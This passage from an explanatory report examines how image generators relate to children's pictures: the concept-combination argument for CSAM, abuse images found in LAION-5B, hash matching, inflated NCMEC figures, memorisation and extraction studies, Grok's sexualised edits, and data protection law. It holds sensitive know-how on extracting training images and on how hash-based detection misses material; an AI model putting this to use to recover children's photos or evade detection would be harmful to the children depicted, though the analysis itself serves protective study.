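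In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for such a threshold in real image generators. They took 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and two sets of 400 artistic styles that already appeared in the training data at different frequencies. They generated 1,000 pictures for each, measured how closely these resembled the real ones, and looked for the frequency at which the resemblance jumped. The cleanest method would be to train one model with 100 pictures of a person, another with 200 and so on, but that is far too expensive.

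The jump came at 234 to 527 training pictures for faces, depending on the model and on whether the people were politicians or celebrities. It came at 112 to 241 for artistic styles. The researchers summarise the range as 200 to 600, which leaves out their lowest results.

The method assumes that a model learns the same amount from every picture of a person, and Verma and colleagues found cases where this fails. One woman appeared in 706 pictures but was alone in only six of them, and the models imitated her poorly. The models imitated an actress better than her count of 172 pictures predicted, but that count had missed over 12,000 pictures under another spelling of her name. As a check, they asked 15 people to judge the likenesses of 40 celebrities, and these judgements agreed with the threshold in 82.5% of cases.

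A boy who appears in a dozen pictures on his mother's blog is far below these numbers, so a model is unlikely to produce a recognisable likeness of him from his name alone. This does not apply to fine-tuning, which needs only a few photographs. Having so few pictures of him also does not prevent combination, because a model learns the general concept of a child from all the pictures of children together. Even the most cautious estimate for LAION-5B was 20 million such pictures, tens of thousands of times the threshold for a single face.

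### The argument from combination

The case that harmless pictures can contribute to abusive output rests on four premises:

1. The training dataset contains enough ordinary pictures of children for a model to learn what children look like.
2. It contains enough sexual pictures of adults for the model to learn sexual content.
3. The model can separate both concepts from the pictures in which it found them.
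4. It can join these two concepts in particular, although it has never seen them joined.

If all four are true, the model can produce CSAM without having trained on any. Creţu and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to prevent this must remove at least one of the two concepts from the training data.

The best-supported part of the argument is the number of pictures, since LAION-5B very probably contains many millions of each kind. But not every model's training data is like this. If a developer removes sexual pictures before training, the strength of the argument depends on how much sexual content remains.

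The evidence for separability is good but indirect, because all of it concerns other concepts. It includes Wiedemer and colleagues' finding on real web data and a good deal of work on shapes and faces. Children and adult sexual content both appear on the web in great variety, the condition Sethi and colleagues found most helpful.

One could reasonably dispute the last premise. Diffusion models do combine many concepts, but the panda example suggests that they may not be able to combine every pair. Ordinary pictures of children are by definition never sexual, and a model may learn this as part of the concept, as it seems to have learned that pandas are black and white. The comparison is imperfect because pandas have one appearance and children have many, but examples involving shapes aren't enough to dismiss it.

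Generating an abuse image may also require more than recombination. School photographs and adult pornography together leave out some of what such an image would show, so a model would have to extrapolate, which models do badly. The result would probably contain errors, but it could still be recognisably sexual and recognisably of a child, and the definition of CSAM does not require accuracy.

### Sexualised associations in web data

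One study offers fairly direct evidence on whether models keep children apart from sexual content. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) examined nine CLIP-type models trained on web pictures. They adapted experiments that psychologists use to measure whether people treat a woman as a body rather than a person.

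The models linked emotions such as anger and sadness more strongly with fully clothed women than with partly clothed ones. An automatic captioning program used words for emotion less than half as often when a woman was partly clothed. Pictures of female scientists, doctors and executives were also more likely to match sexual descriptions than pictures of men in the same jobs.

The researchers then had two early image generators make pictures of girls and boys, and ran the results through an automatic detector of sexual content. It flagged up to 73% of the pictures of girls and at most 9% of the pictures of boys. If the models had learned that children and sexual content do not go together, the rate for girls should have been low too.

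One likely reason for the difference is that "girl" often means a grown woman in web captions, so the word may carry associations from adult pictures into pictures of children. That would resemble Okawa and colleagues' small triangles, because when two features often appear together in the training data, a prompt for one can also produce the other.

The 73% figure is the highest rate the researchers found, not an average. An automatic detector judged the pictures, and such detectors make mistakes. A picture it flags as sexual may also fall far short of the legal definition of CSAM. The generators were early ones, and later developers have had time to change their data and safeguards.

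More recent evidence is mixed. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), people who rated generated pictures found those of women less sexualised when the description was neutral. Negatively worded descriptions led to more sexualised pictures of both women and men. The study also raises the concern that some pictures combined a youthful appearance with sexualisation.

Such associations can come directly from the training data. Girrbach and colleagues compared LAION-400M with the output of two early versions of Stable Diffusion. For words such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated how often women appeared in the captioned pictures and in the generated ones. A straight line fitted to the results explained about 64% of the variation between words in the models' output. For CLIP models the share was between 57% and 71%, depending on the test pictures. The rest may come from indirect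 links between words, or from training that amplifies a bias. Wolfe and colleagues' result could plausibly have a similar origin, but the study doesn't demonstrate this because it measured gender, not sexualisation.

Even a perfectly accurate detector would not have settled whether the models sexualised girls by combining things they had learned separately, because contamination of the training data could also have contributed. The result is direct evidence that early models sexualised children, but only indirect evidence of how they came to do so.

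### Why nobody has run the decisive experiment

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train a model on data that certainly contained no abuse images but still included ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual content, and then test whether the model could produce CSAM. If it could, the experiment would itself create CSAM. Creţu and colleagues rule out experiments on CSAM for legal and ethical reasons.

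Researchers therefore rely on stand-ins. Creţu and colleagues chose children wearing glasses because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. They found that models could still produce such pictures after a filter had removed most children from the training data. This test is closer to the real problem than circles and triangles are, but children wear glasses in ordinary photographs, so unfiltered training data may already include examples of the combination.

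A better test of the last premise would be to choose two harmless concepts that are both common on the web, remove every picture that contains both, and train a large model on the rest. Finding all of those pictures among billions would be difficult. Training at the scale of Stable Diffusion also takes hundreds of specialised processors, which was more than Creţu and colleagues could afford.

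## The part played by abuse images in the same datasets

O'Brien and Hadero (2023) report in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* that, until late 2023, researchers working against child abuse thought image generators without safeguards produced CSAM only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and harmless pictures of children. In December 2023, David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had found real abuse images through the links in LAION-5B. Early versions of Stable Diffusion may therefore have learned from abuse images too.

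### How software recognises a known image

Most researchers cannot legally search for CSAM, even to have it removed. Hash matching lets them check a collection without looking at the pictures. When analysts at a child protection organisation confirm that an image is illegal, they compute a short digital fingerprint of it, called a hash, and share the hash instead of the image. Developers can then compare the hashes of their own files with the shared hashes.

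An exact, or cryptographic, hash changes completely if a single pixel does, so the hash of a half-size copy of the red kite photograph won't match the original's. A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, so the copy's hash stays close to the original's. Suppose a perceptual hash consists of 64 ones and zeros. The copy's hash might differ from the original's in three of them, and an unrelated photograph's in about half. Software that accepts up to ten differences will match the copy and reject the unrelated photograph. If it accepts 20, it will match more heavily altered copies, but also some unrelated pictures.

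LAION-5B contains billions of pictures, so software that wrongly matched just one in a million would flag 5,850 harmless ones.

Hash matching finds an image only if someone has already found it, judged it illegal and put its hash on the list. The lists keep growing, so a collection with no matches in January may have some in June. Thiel thinks this partly explains why abuse images remained on large, ordinary platforms where a crawler could reach them. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, he said that platforms usually check a picture when someone uploads it. They can miss pictures that were uploaded before the checks began, or whose hashes were added to the list later.

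To find unlisted images, researchers need a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to estimate how likely a picture is to be CSAM. It can flag a picture that nobody has reported, but it makes mistakes, so someone with legal permission has to check what it flags.

### What the Stanford study found

Thiel's team began in September 2023, after an outsider told them of suspicious content in the dataset. Their first sample produced no matches. They then checked hundreds of thousands of the dataset's 5.85 billion pictures, concentrating on those most likely to be illegal.

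The team sent links to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing service, which fetched and checked the pictures itself. They ran a classifier from Thorn on pictures that PhotoDNA had not matched, and compared the exact hashes published with the dataset against a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The team viewed no abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The team passed links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose analysts could legally view the pictures and confirm what they showed.

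Researchers found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The other 2,218 may also have included CSAM. In some pictures, for example, the analysts could not judge the person's age.

The true total was probably higher. About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, though a developer who had downloaded the pictures earlier might still have them. If abuse images were as common behind the dead links as behind the live ones, the original number would have been about 1.4 times (1/0.7) what the team found. Thiel expected abuse images to disappear faster than other pictures, and his "gut feeling" was that the total could be two to five times as high. However, scaling up the team's results can't give a total for LAION-5B, because the team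 deliberately looked where abuse images were most likely.

LAION had tried to filter out illegal images with its own software and lists of words. Thiel told Hendrix that if LAION's developers had consulted a child protection organisation, they could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the dataset. Images not yet identified as abuse would still have remained.

### Whether a few thousand images matter

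About one in 1.8 million of the dataset's entries is a suspected abuse image. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, Thiel wrote that these images probably have some influence on a model's output, but do not necessarily change it drastically beyond what the model can already produce by combining concepts.

A model can learn from even a tiny share of a huge dataset. Verma and colleagues estimate that a model needs roughly 200 to 600 pictures to imitate a face or an artistic style, far fewer than 3,226. The comparison is loose, because those pictures showed one person or one style, usually named in the caption, while abuse images vary in both content and captions. But abuse images could also supply details that a model relying on combination would have to guess.

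Thiel found identical copies of some abuse images, which could increase their influence because a model trains on the same picture more than once. This repetition matters most to survivors whose images have circulated for years, since a model may learn the features of a particular child.

On the other hand, if a model can already combine the two concepts well, a few thousand direct examples may add little. Also, not every model was trained on all of them. When LAION later checked the dataset against several lists of hashes, it found between 788 and about 1,260 matches in the English-language part, one of the parts used for Stable Diffusion. The range is wide because the lists overlap.

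Contamination therefore seems more likely to have affected how accurate the output was, and whether it resembled particular victims, than whether early models could produce CSAM at all. This judgement assumes that models can combine these two concepts, which nobody has tested directly.

### What a clean test would need

Combination alone would be unlikely to explain a generated picture that closely resembled a known victim. But someone could have fine-tuned the model on pictures of the victim, or given it one to alter.

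A controlled test would compare models trained on two copies of the same dataset, one with the abuse images removed. Researchers would need to train several models on each copy, since two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models. They would also need to find every abuse image, including those not on any list. Any left in the filtered copy would make contamination look less important than it was. The test would also be unlawful, because it would mean knowingly training a model on CSAM.

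A harmless version of the experiment could use kites and cathedrals. Researchers would train one model on a large dataset without any pictures of the two together, then train further models after putting back 300, 3,000 and 30,000 such pictures. If the model with 3,000 drew kites in cathedrals no better than the model with none, a few thousand direct examples would seem to add little to a model's ability to combine the two. If it did much better, that would suggest that abuse images in training data contribute more to a generator's ability to produce new ones.

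In the closest existing experiment, Creţu and colleagues compared models trained with and without a filter for images of children, using children wearing glasses as a stand-in for abuse images. The filter aimed to remove all children, with or without glasses, so it reduced both the direct examples and the images a model could combine to produce similar output. The result therefore cannot show how much each contributes.

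### The withdrawal and re-release of LAION-5B

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's study came out. LAION had learned of the findings from the press and complained that Stanford should have warned it first.

Removing the links was difficult because anyone could have compared the old and new versions of the dataset and used a short list of deleted entries to find abuse images. LAION (2024) explained in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* that it had removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time so that a comparison would not single out the illegal ones.

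LAION released the cleaned version on 30 August 2024. It had checked the old dataset against 16.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre, and others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported as confirmed. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because it did not open the links and thinks many were dead. It also says the figure refutes claims that the dataset linked to many thousands of abuse images.

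That goes too far, because the figure is an upper bound only on the images that LAION's partners knew about and its method could match. LAION used exact hashes, which miss altered copies, and no hash list covers abuse images that nobody has reported. Only 1,714 of the 3,114 hashes Thiel supplied matched anything. LAION's further deletions probably removed some of the images the hashes missed, but nobody knows how many.

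LAION published the cleaned dataset in two versions. For one, it removed about 65 million entries that software had rated as very probably sexual and whose text also looked suspicious. For the stricter version, it removed about 176 million, aiming to exclude most sexual pictures of any kind. A model trained on the stricter version would learn from much less adult sexual content, so it would have less to combine with what it learned from non-sexual images of children.

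The ordinary pictures of children largely stayed in both. LAION removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the pictures might reveal children's private information. Even if LAION-5B contained only 20 million pictures of children, the most cautious estimate given earlier, those links would account for about one in 50,000 of them. LAION was looking for illegal content, sexual content and specific breaches of privacy, and an ordinary photograph of a child at a village show does not fall into any of these categories.

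The new dataset also did not change models already trained on the old one. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but called for "tainted models" to be withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company Runway took down one older model that August, but people who had downloaded it could keep their copies.

In July 2026, plaintiffs in a class action added Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. They allege that it released an early open-weight model knowing that the model had been trained on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. Stability AI told NPR that it had robust safeguards and that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit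 against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026).

### What the American reporting figures count

Companies in the United States report suspected child sexual exploitation to NCMEC's CyberTipline. According to NCMEC, the tipline received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports did not concern generated images, so the twenty-fold increase from 2024 does not measure growth in AI-generated CSAM.

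Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of the AI-related reports to NCMEC after scanning training data. Other companies submitted more than 12,000 about CSAM in their own training data. Together, these make up about 74% of the total. NCMEC's *The work never stops* also lists a little over 7,000 reports of users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM, and more than 30,000 others about users who had tried to generate it.

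The confusion arose partly from the reporting form. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford explains in her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies ticked for anything from a generated picture to an old photograph in a training dataset. In July 2025 the New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year as evidence of a flood of generated material. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, or 78%, and later said none involved AI-generated images. Its software had matched files in training data to hashes of known CSAM.

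Amazon said that a high percentage of those matches were false positives because it had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold" (The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, 2026). Pfefferkorn adds that, according to NCMEC, the reports included neither the files nor their hashes, so NCMEC could not check them.

LAION found 2,236 matches among the 5.85 billion entries in LAION-5B. At that rate, Amazon would have had to scan nearly three trillion pictures to find 1.1 million matches. Amazon may have used worse sources, and perceptual hashes find altered copies that LAION's exact hashes would miss, but loose matching probably explains much of the difference.

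The reports are still good evidence that contamination extends beyond LAION, since several companies found suspected CSAM in material they had collected for training. They do not show that any model was trained on it, because developers also use scanning to keep such images out of training.

Without Amazon's submissions, about 400,000 reports remain for 2025, roughly six times the 2024 total of 67,000. That comparison is uncertain because Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, which would be nearly half of that year's total if NCMEC counted them as AI-related.

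### The lawsuit over Grok's training data

On 26 August 2026, a survivor of childhood sexual abuse filed a proposed class action against Elon Musk's company xAI in federal court in San Jose, according to the Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026). The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, alleges that xAI trained its AI system, Grok, on images of her abuse. She also alleges that xAI used CSAM generated by Grok for further training.

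xAI did not respond to a request for comment for CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train*. In January, Musk had written that he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. He was talking about the system's output, months before this suit, and did not address what it had trained on.

The plaintiff bases part of her case on xAI's policies, which she says make public posts on X and Grok's own output eligible for training. But xAI may not have used everything that was eligible. One passage of the complaint is conditional, beginning "If such material entered training", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It*.

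She also alleges that known hashes of her images have turned up in deepfakes made with Grok. A match would be serious evidence about what Grok produced, but it would not prove that xAI had trained on her images, because a user could have uploaded one for Grok to alter. If xAI kept its training data or hashes of it, investigators could check for her known images directly, but they still would not learn how much those images had contributed to what Grok could do.

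## What it means for the children in the pictures

The plaintiff in the Grok lawsuit alleges that xAI trained on images of her abuse, but most children in training datasets appear in ordinary pictures. These pictures can still lead to three kinds of harm. Collecting a picture takes it out of the setting the child's family chose, which reduces the child's privacy. A model may later reproduce the picture. Someone may also alter a photograph of the child to make a sexual image.

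### Privacy lost at collection

The mother of the boy with the pumpkin expected a few relatives to see his photograph. Once it is in a dataset, anyone who downloads the table can see it, along with a caption that gives his age. He loses some privacy even if nobody trains a model on the picture.

Although the photograph was already public, few strangers would ever have found the page. That gave him some privacy, which he lost when the photograph was added to the dataset. The argument that a child in a public photograph has no privacy to lose is stronger for a picture in a school's online prospectus than for one on a blog with a dozen readers.

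Copying a child's picture can violate customs that people collecting training data are unlikely to know about. Human Rights Watch points out that, during periods of mourning, many First Nations peoples in Australia restrict the reproduction of photographs of people who have died. A family can take such a picture off its own website during mourning, but it can't recall the copies that developers have downloaded.

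### Models that reproduce their training pictures

Researchers say that a model has memorised a picture if it can produce a near-copy of it. In an early study, Somepalli and colleagues (2022) generated 9,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion, using captions from its training data. About 170 of the results (1.88%) closely matched a training picture. The team also counted partial copies, such as a copied object in a new scene. Pictures that were repeated in the training data seemed more likely to be copied. The training pictures behind the close matches appeared 34.1 times each on average, compared with 11.6 times for randomly chosen ones.

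A few weeks later, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, applied a stricter test. A computer stores a picture as a list of d numbers, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. The distance between two pictures a and b is then

ℓ₂(a, b) = √( Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Identical pictures have a distance of 0. If every number in a copy were 0.1 too high, the distance would be 0.1. The researchers counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance from a training picture was 0.15 or less. A new, recognisable portrait of Barack Obama did not count because it was not close to any single training picture.

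Researchers took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training data of an early Stable Diffusion model and generated 500 images from the caption of each. A model normally produces a different image each time, so they looked for captions that kept producing nearly the same one. They found 94 copies by a strict measure and 109 after checking by eye, or about one for every 3,200 pictures they tried. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, and 58% of the copies were photographs of a recognisable person.

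That rate is a poor guide to the risk for a typical family photograph, because the researchers deliberately chose the pictures most likely to have been memorised. In a more relevant test, they tried to recover the 10,000 most unusual pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and recovered none. With Google's Imagen, they tried 500 and recovered three, each of which appeared only once in its training data. Imagen had more than twice as many parameters and had trained for longer on a smaller dataset. A picture that appears only once can therefore still be recovered, though this is less likely.

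Removing duplicates before training should help, though it doesn't catch everything. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, recovered training pictures from several later systems, including Midjourney v4. Some were what Webster calls template verbatims, in which the model reproduces most of a picture but changes part of it. For example, a shop might advertise one cushion in forty fabrics, using the same photograph of a sofa each time. Software that looks for duplicates could keep all forty pictures, so the model would be trained on the same sofa forty times.

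More recent work helps explain why copying is not more common. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) describes experiments with models trained on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale pictures of celebrities' faces. The training time needed before a model began to copy grew in proportion to the number of pictures. At that rate, a model that began to copy after 10,000 steps with 1,000 pictures would take about 10 million steps with a million pictures. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern and concludes that large-scale training usually ends long before copying would start. It also reports that larger models begin to copy sooner.

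These results describe the dataset as a whole. A model trains far more on a picture with hundreds of duplicates than on other pictures, which probably explains how it can memorise that picture while learning only general features from the rest.

There is less evidence about newer generators. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) notes that few verified examples of memorisation exist for SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. To test a remedy, the researchers first had to fine-tune SDXL on 51 pictures so that it memorised them. The shortage may mean that newer models copy less, or just that fewer people have looked. The experiment also suggests that fine-tuning a model on a small collection carries its own risk. If a school fine-tuned a model on fifty class photographs to illustrate its brochures, the model might well reproduce a pupil's photograph.

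### Whether models leak children's pictures

Human Rights Watch wrote in 2024 that models trained on LAION-5B are "notorious for leaking private information" and can reproduce identical copies of photographs and medical records. LAION disputed that such models could reproduce personal data verbatim.

LAION's denial is too broad. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION's data, and Nasr and colleagues recovered dozens of photographs of recognisable people from the model, some almost pixel-perfect. The denial could be defended if "verbatim" means an exact copy of the file, but that distinction would make no difference to the person in the photograph.

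Human Rights Watch is right that leaks are possible, but its wording suggests that they are more common than the studies found. Most of the photographs it reported came from sources such as family blogs and school websites, and a model trained on billions of pictures is unlikely to reproduce one that has only one or two copies online. The risk is higher for a child whose photograph ran in two hundred newspapers after a spelling competition. None of these studies gave a separate rate for children.

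According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), earlier methods of recovering pictures also needed extra information, such as known captions or the training data itself. A casual user is therefore less likely to recover a picture by accident, but anyone can get this information when the dataset is public.

The evidence is weaker still for medical records. LAION-5B contained patients' photographs, but Nasr and colleagues did not report recovering any. Nicholas Carlini, one of the study's lead researchers, worries in *privacy copyright and generative models* (2025) about a hospital training a model on patient data and then releasing it. A children's hospital would have a much smaller collection than LAION's, and the results on dataset size suggest that its model could begin to copy much sooner.

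### Altered pictures and a child's likeness

Image-editing models accept a photograph along with a written request. The user supplies the child's face, so the model doesn't need to have seen that child before. It fills in whatever the photograph doesn't show using what it learned in training from pictures of other children and of adults.

Human Rights Watch recorded at least 85 girls in six Brazilian states who said that classmates had harassed them with sexual images made from their social media photographs. In June 2024, about 50 girls in Melbourne reported similar images. The classmates already had the photographs, so the harassment did not depend on whether LAION also had them.

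Removing a child's picture from a dataset doesn't protect that child from altered images, and it wouldn't noticeably weaken the model's general ability to depict children. Keeping the photograph away from strangers does help, but classmates and relatives can often still see it. The remaining protection has to come from the editing service's operator or the law.

### The Grok images of January 2026

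In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of his social media platform X could use Grok to edit any picture posted there with one click. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) describes how people used ordinary photographs posted online to make sexualised images of women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors.

The best-known estimate of the scale comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. Software picked out sexualised images that might show children, and human reviewers found that 101 of them, about 0.5% of the sample, showed someone clearly under 18. At that rate, Grok produced an estimated 23,338 such images in 11 days.

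The sample was random, so it can be used to estimate the total, unlike the Human Rights Watch photographs. Allowing for sampling error, the 101 images found imply a total of between about 19,000 and 28,000. The true figure could be higher, because the reviewers could not correct for images that the software missed, and they left out older teenagers whose age was unclear.

The estimate counts sexualised images and does not measure CSAM. The Center counted a photorealistic image as sexualised if it showed a person in underwear or swimwear, or in a sexual position or situation, and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing CSAM. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats the 23,000 as CSAM images, which the method can't support. Some of the images may well have met the legal definition, but nobody has published a count.

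The Center also did not collect the original photographs or the requests, so it can't say how many images were altered pictures of real children, how many Grok generated from a description alone, or how many different children they showed.

A separate sample by the research group AI Forensics gives a similar impression of Grok's output in general. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of its images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in "minimal attire", while the Center classed 65% of the images in its sample as sexualised. The two groups used different definitions, and the comparison doesn't test the Center's figure for children.

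X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. It could do this because Grok runs on the company's own service.

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, it welcomed X's new restrictions but kept the case open (Ofcom, 2026). It later decided to focus on whether X had met its duties to protect people from illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed, it must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, also opened an investigation, as the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* notes.

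The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create, was still open in early December 2026. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". A new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools also took effect in early December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

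In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection law on 23 November, Rankin reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies' "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, blames "bad actors" who found ways to misuse the tool and says it promptly tightened its protections. New Mexico has since filed its own suit, which names Musk himself, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

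### The law on training with children's pictures

These cases mostly concern what Grok produced. Whether a company may train on a child's picture depends mainly on data protection law, which varies by country.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a photograph of an identifiable child as personal data, so a collector needs a legal basis for using it. If that basis is consent, the consent must be informed and specific. A company that scrapes a family's blog without contacting them doesn't have such consent, even if the parent who posted the picture was happy for anyone to see it.

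Developers therefore usually rely on "legitimate interests". Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the test. A company must have a legitimate interest, need the data to pursue it, and then weigh that interest against the rights of the person concerned, "in particular where the data subject is a child".

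A company could probably show a legitimate interest in building an image generator, but it would have more trouble showing that it needed the identifiable face and exact caption of the boy with the pumpkin. On the final question, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised in its Opinion 28/2024 that people's reasonable expectations matter, including whether they knew their data was online. A six-year-old has no such expectations, and his mother meant the picture for relatives abroad.

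None of this amounts to a ban, and the Board accepts that legitimate interests can justify training an AI model in some cases. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts, some of which inevitably show children. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to explicitly allow the use of legitimate interests for AI.

Medical pictures have stronger protection. A photograph of a toddler's rash, captioned with the name of the illness, is probably health data, and collecting health data requires a further justification. One such justification is that the person has plainly made the data public, but a toddler has not done that, and a hospital probably could not do it on the child's behalf.

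Regulators have also looked at data about people who don't use a service. In November 2026 the Irish regulator asked X to stop training AI on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, and X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). The case wasn't specifically about children, but children in their parents' photographs are in much the same position.

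Brazil's data protection law requires anyone who uses a child's data to act in the child's best interests. In July 2024 the national regulator ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the order the following month after Meta made several commitments, including not to use data from the accounts of under-18s. That commitment doesn't fully cover family photographs, which parents post from their own accounts. Brazil's newer law on children's safety online, in force since March 2026, mainly regulates services that children are likely to use, so it isn't well suited to regulating a company that copies a parent's blog.

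In 2021, Australia's privacy regulator found that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, broke the law by scraping Australians' faces from the web without consent. In 2024, it warned developers that they can't assume they may train AI on personal information just because it is public. Parliament then gave the regulator until 10 December 2026 to produce a Children's Online Privacy Code. Human Rights Watch had asked for the code to ban scraping children's data into AI systems. But the code covers online services that children are likely to use, so it may again leave out companies that build datasets.

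The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act applies to information that websites and apps collect from children under 13, so it generally doesn't cover a photograph that a parent posts and a company scrapes. The act's revised rules require a service to get separate parental consent before it passes a child's data to another company for AI training. Many state privacy laws exempt information that is already public, and most of what scrapers collect is public. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including altered ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. This can help a child once someone has published an altered image, but the law doesn't restrict the collection of the original photograph.

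### Who should remove the pictures

LAION told Human Rights Watch that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal photographs off the internet, and that this was the most effective protection against misuse. It urged Human Rights Watch to contact the families and encourage them to take the photographs down.

Deleting a photograph from the web stops further downloads through LAION's links and keeps other collectors from copying it later. It also makes the photograph harder for a stranger to alter, which removing it from a dataset does not.

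Taking pictures down is good advice to families, but it can't replace precautions by the collector, and the argument that families bear the duty is much less convincing. A family has to know that its picture was collected, and most have no reason to suspect it. Schools and hired photographers had uploaded some of the Australian pictures, so the parents could not delete those themselves. The collector chose to copy the pictures and knows which ones it took. It can also write one rule for millions of them, whereas each family would have to act separately. The GDPR puts the duty on the organisation that decides how to use the data, and a parent's failure to delete a photograph doesn't release that organisation from it.

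LAION removed the pictures it was told about, which showed 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. Human Rights Watch welcomes this in *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* as proof that removal is possible, but also notes that companies' private datasets go unexamined. A parent would therefore not know what to ask those companies to remove.

A parent might instead test the model to find out whether it trained on their child's pictures. Nasr and colleagues tested software that identified over 70% of the pictures a small model had trained on and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Suppose a family has 1,000 photographs and a model trained on ten of them. At those rates, the software would correctly flag about seven and wrongly flag about ten, so most of its flags would be wrong. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations and a set of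 comparison models, which few families could arrange.

### Why deletion does not change a trained model

A developer can't remove one picture's effect from a trained image generator, because each adjustment to the parameters started from the result of the one before.

A hypothetical model has a single parameter that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training example. The examples are 8, 4 and 6, so the parameter moves to 4, stays at 4 and ends at 5. Deleting the 8 from the list afterwards leaves the parameter at 5. If the model had been trained without the 8, the parameter would have moved to 2 and ended at 4. The 8 moved the parameter by 4 but changed the final result by only 1, because each later example halved its effect.

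Anyone can work this out for a model with one parameter. The early Stable Diffusion model that Nasr and colleagues tested had 890 million parameters, and the adjustments depended on one another in far more complicated ways. In practice, nobody can isolate what the pumpkin photograph contributed and subtract it.

The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the picture, but Nasr and colleagues say that training one large diffusion model costs millions of dollars. A developer is unlikely to do that for one family, though it can leave the picture out of its next model. So deleting the picture is still worthwhile, particularly if it has many duplicates and the developer removes them all.

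Developers can also try to stop a finished model from reproducing a picture. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) proposes a method that steers the model away from a memorised picture while it generates a new one. Many developers build on models that someone else trained, so they can't change the training. Such a method may prevent a copy from appearing, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, and anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the method out.

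The European Data Protection Board's opinion also allows regulators to order a model erased if its developer trained it unlawfully and milder measures would not be enough. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission required the company behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, to destroy any algorithms it had built with data collected from under-13s without their parents' permission. But such an order, like Runway's takedown, can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

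## Finding the pictures of children in a dataset

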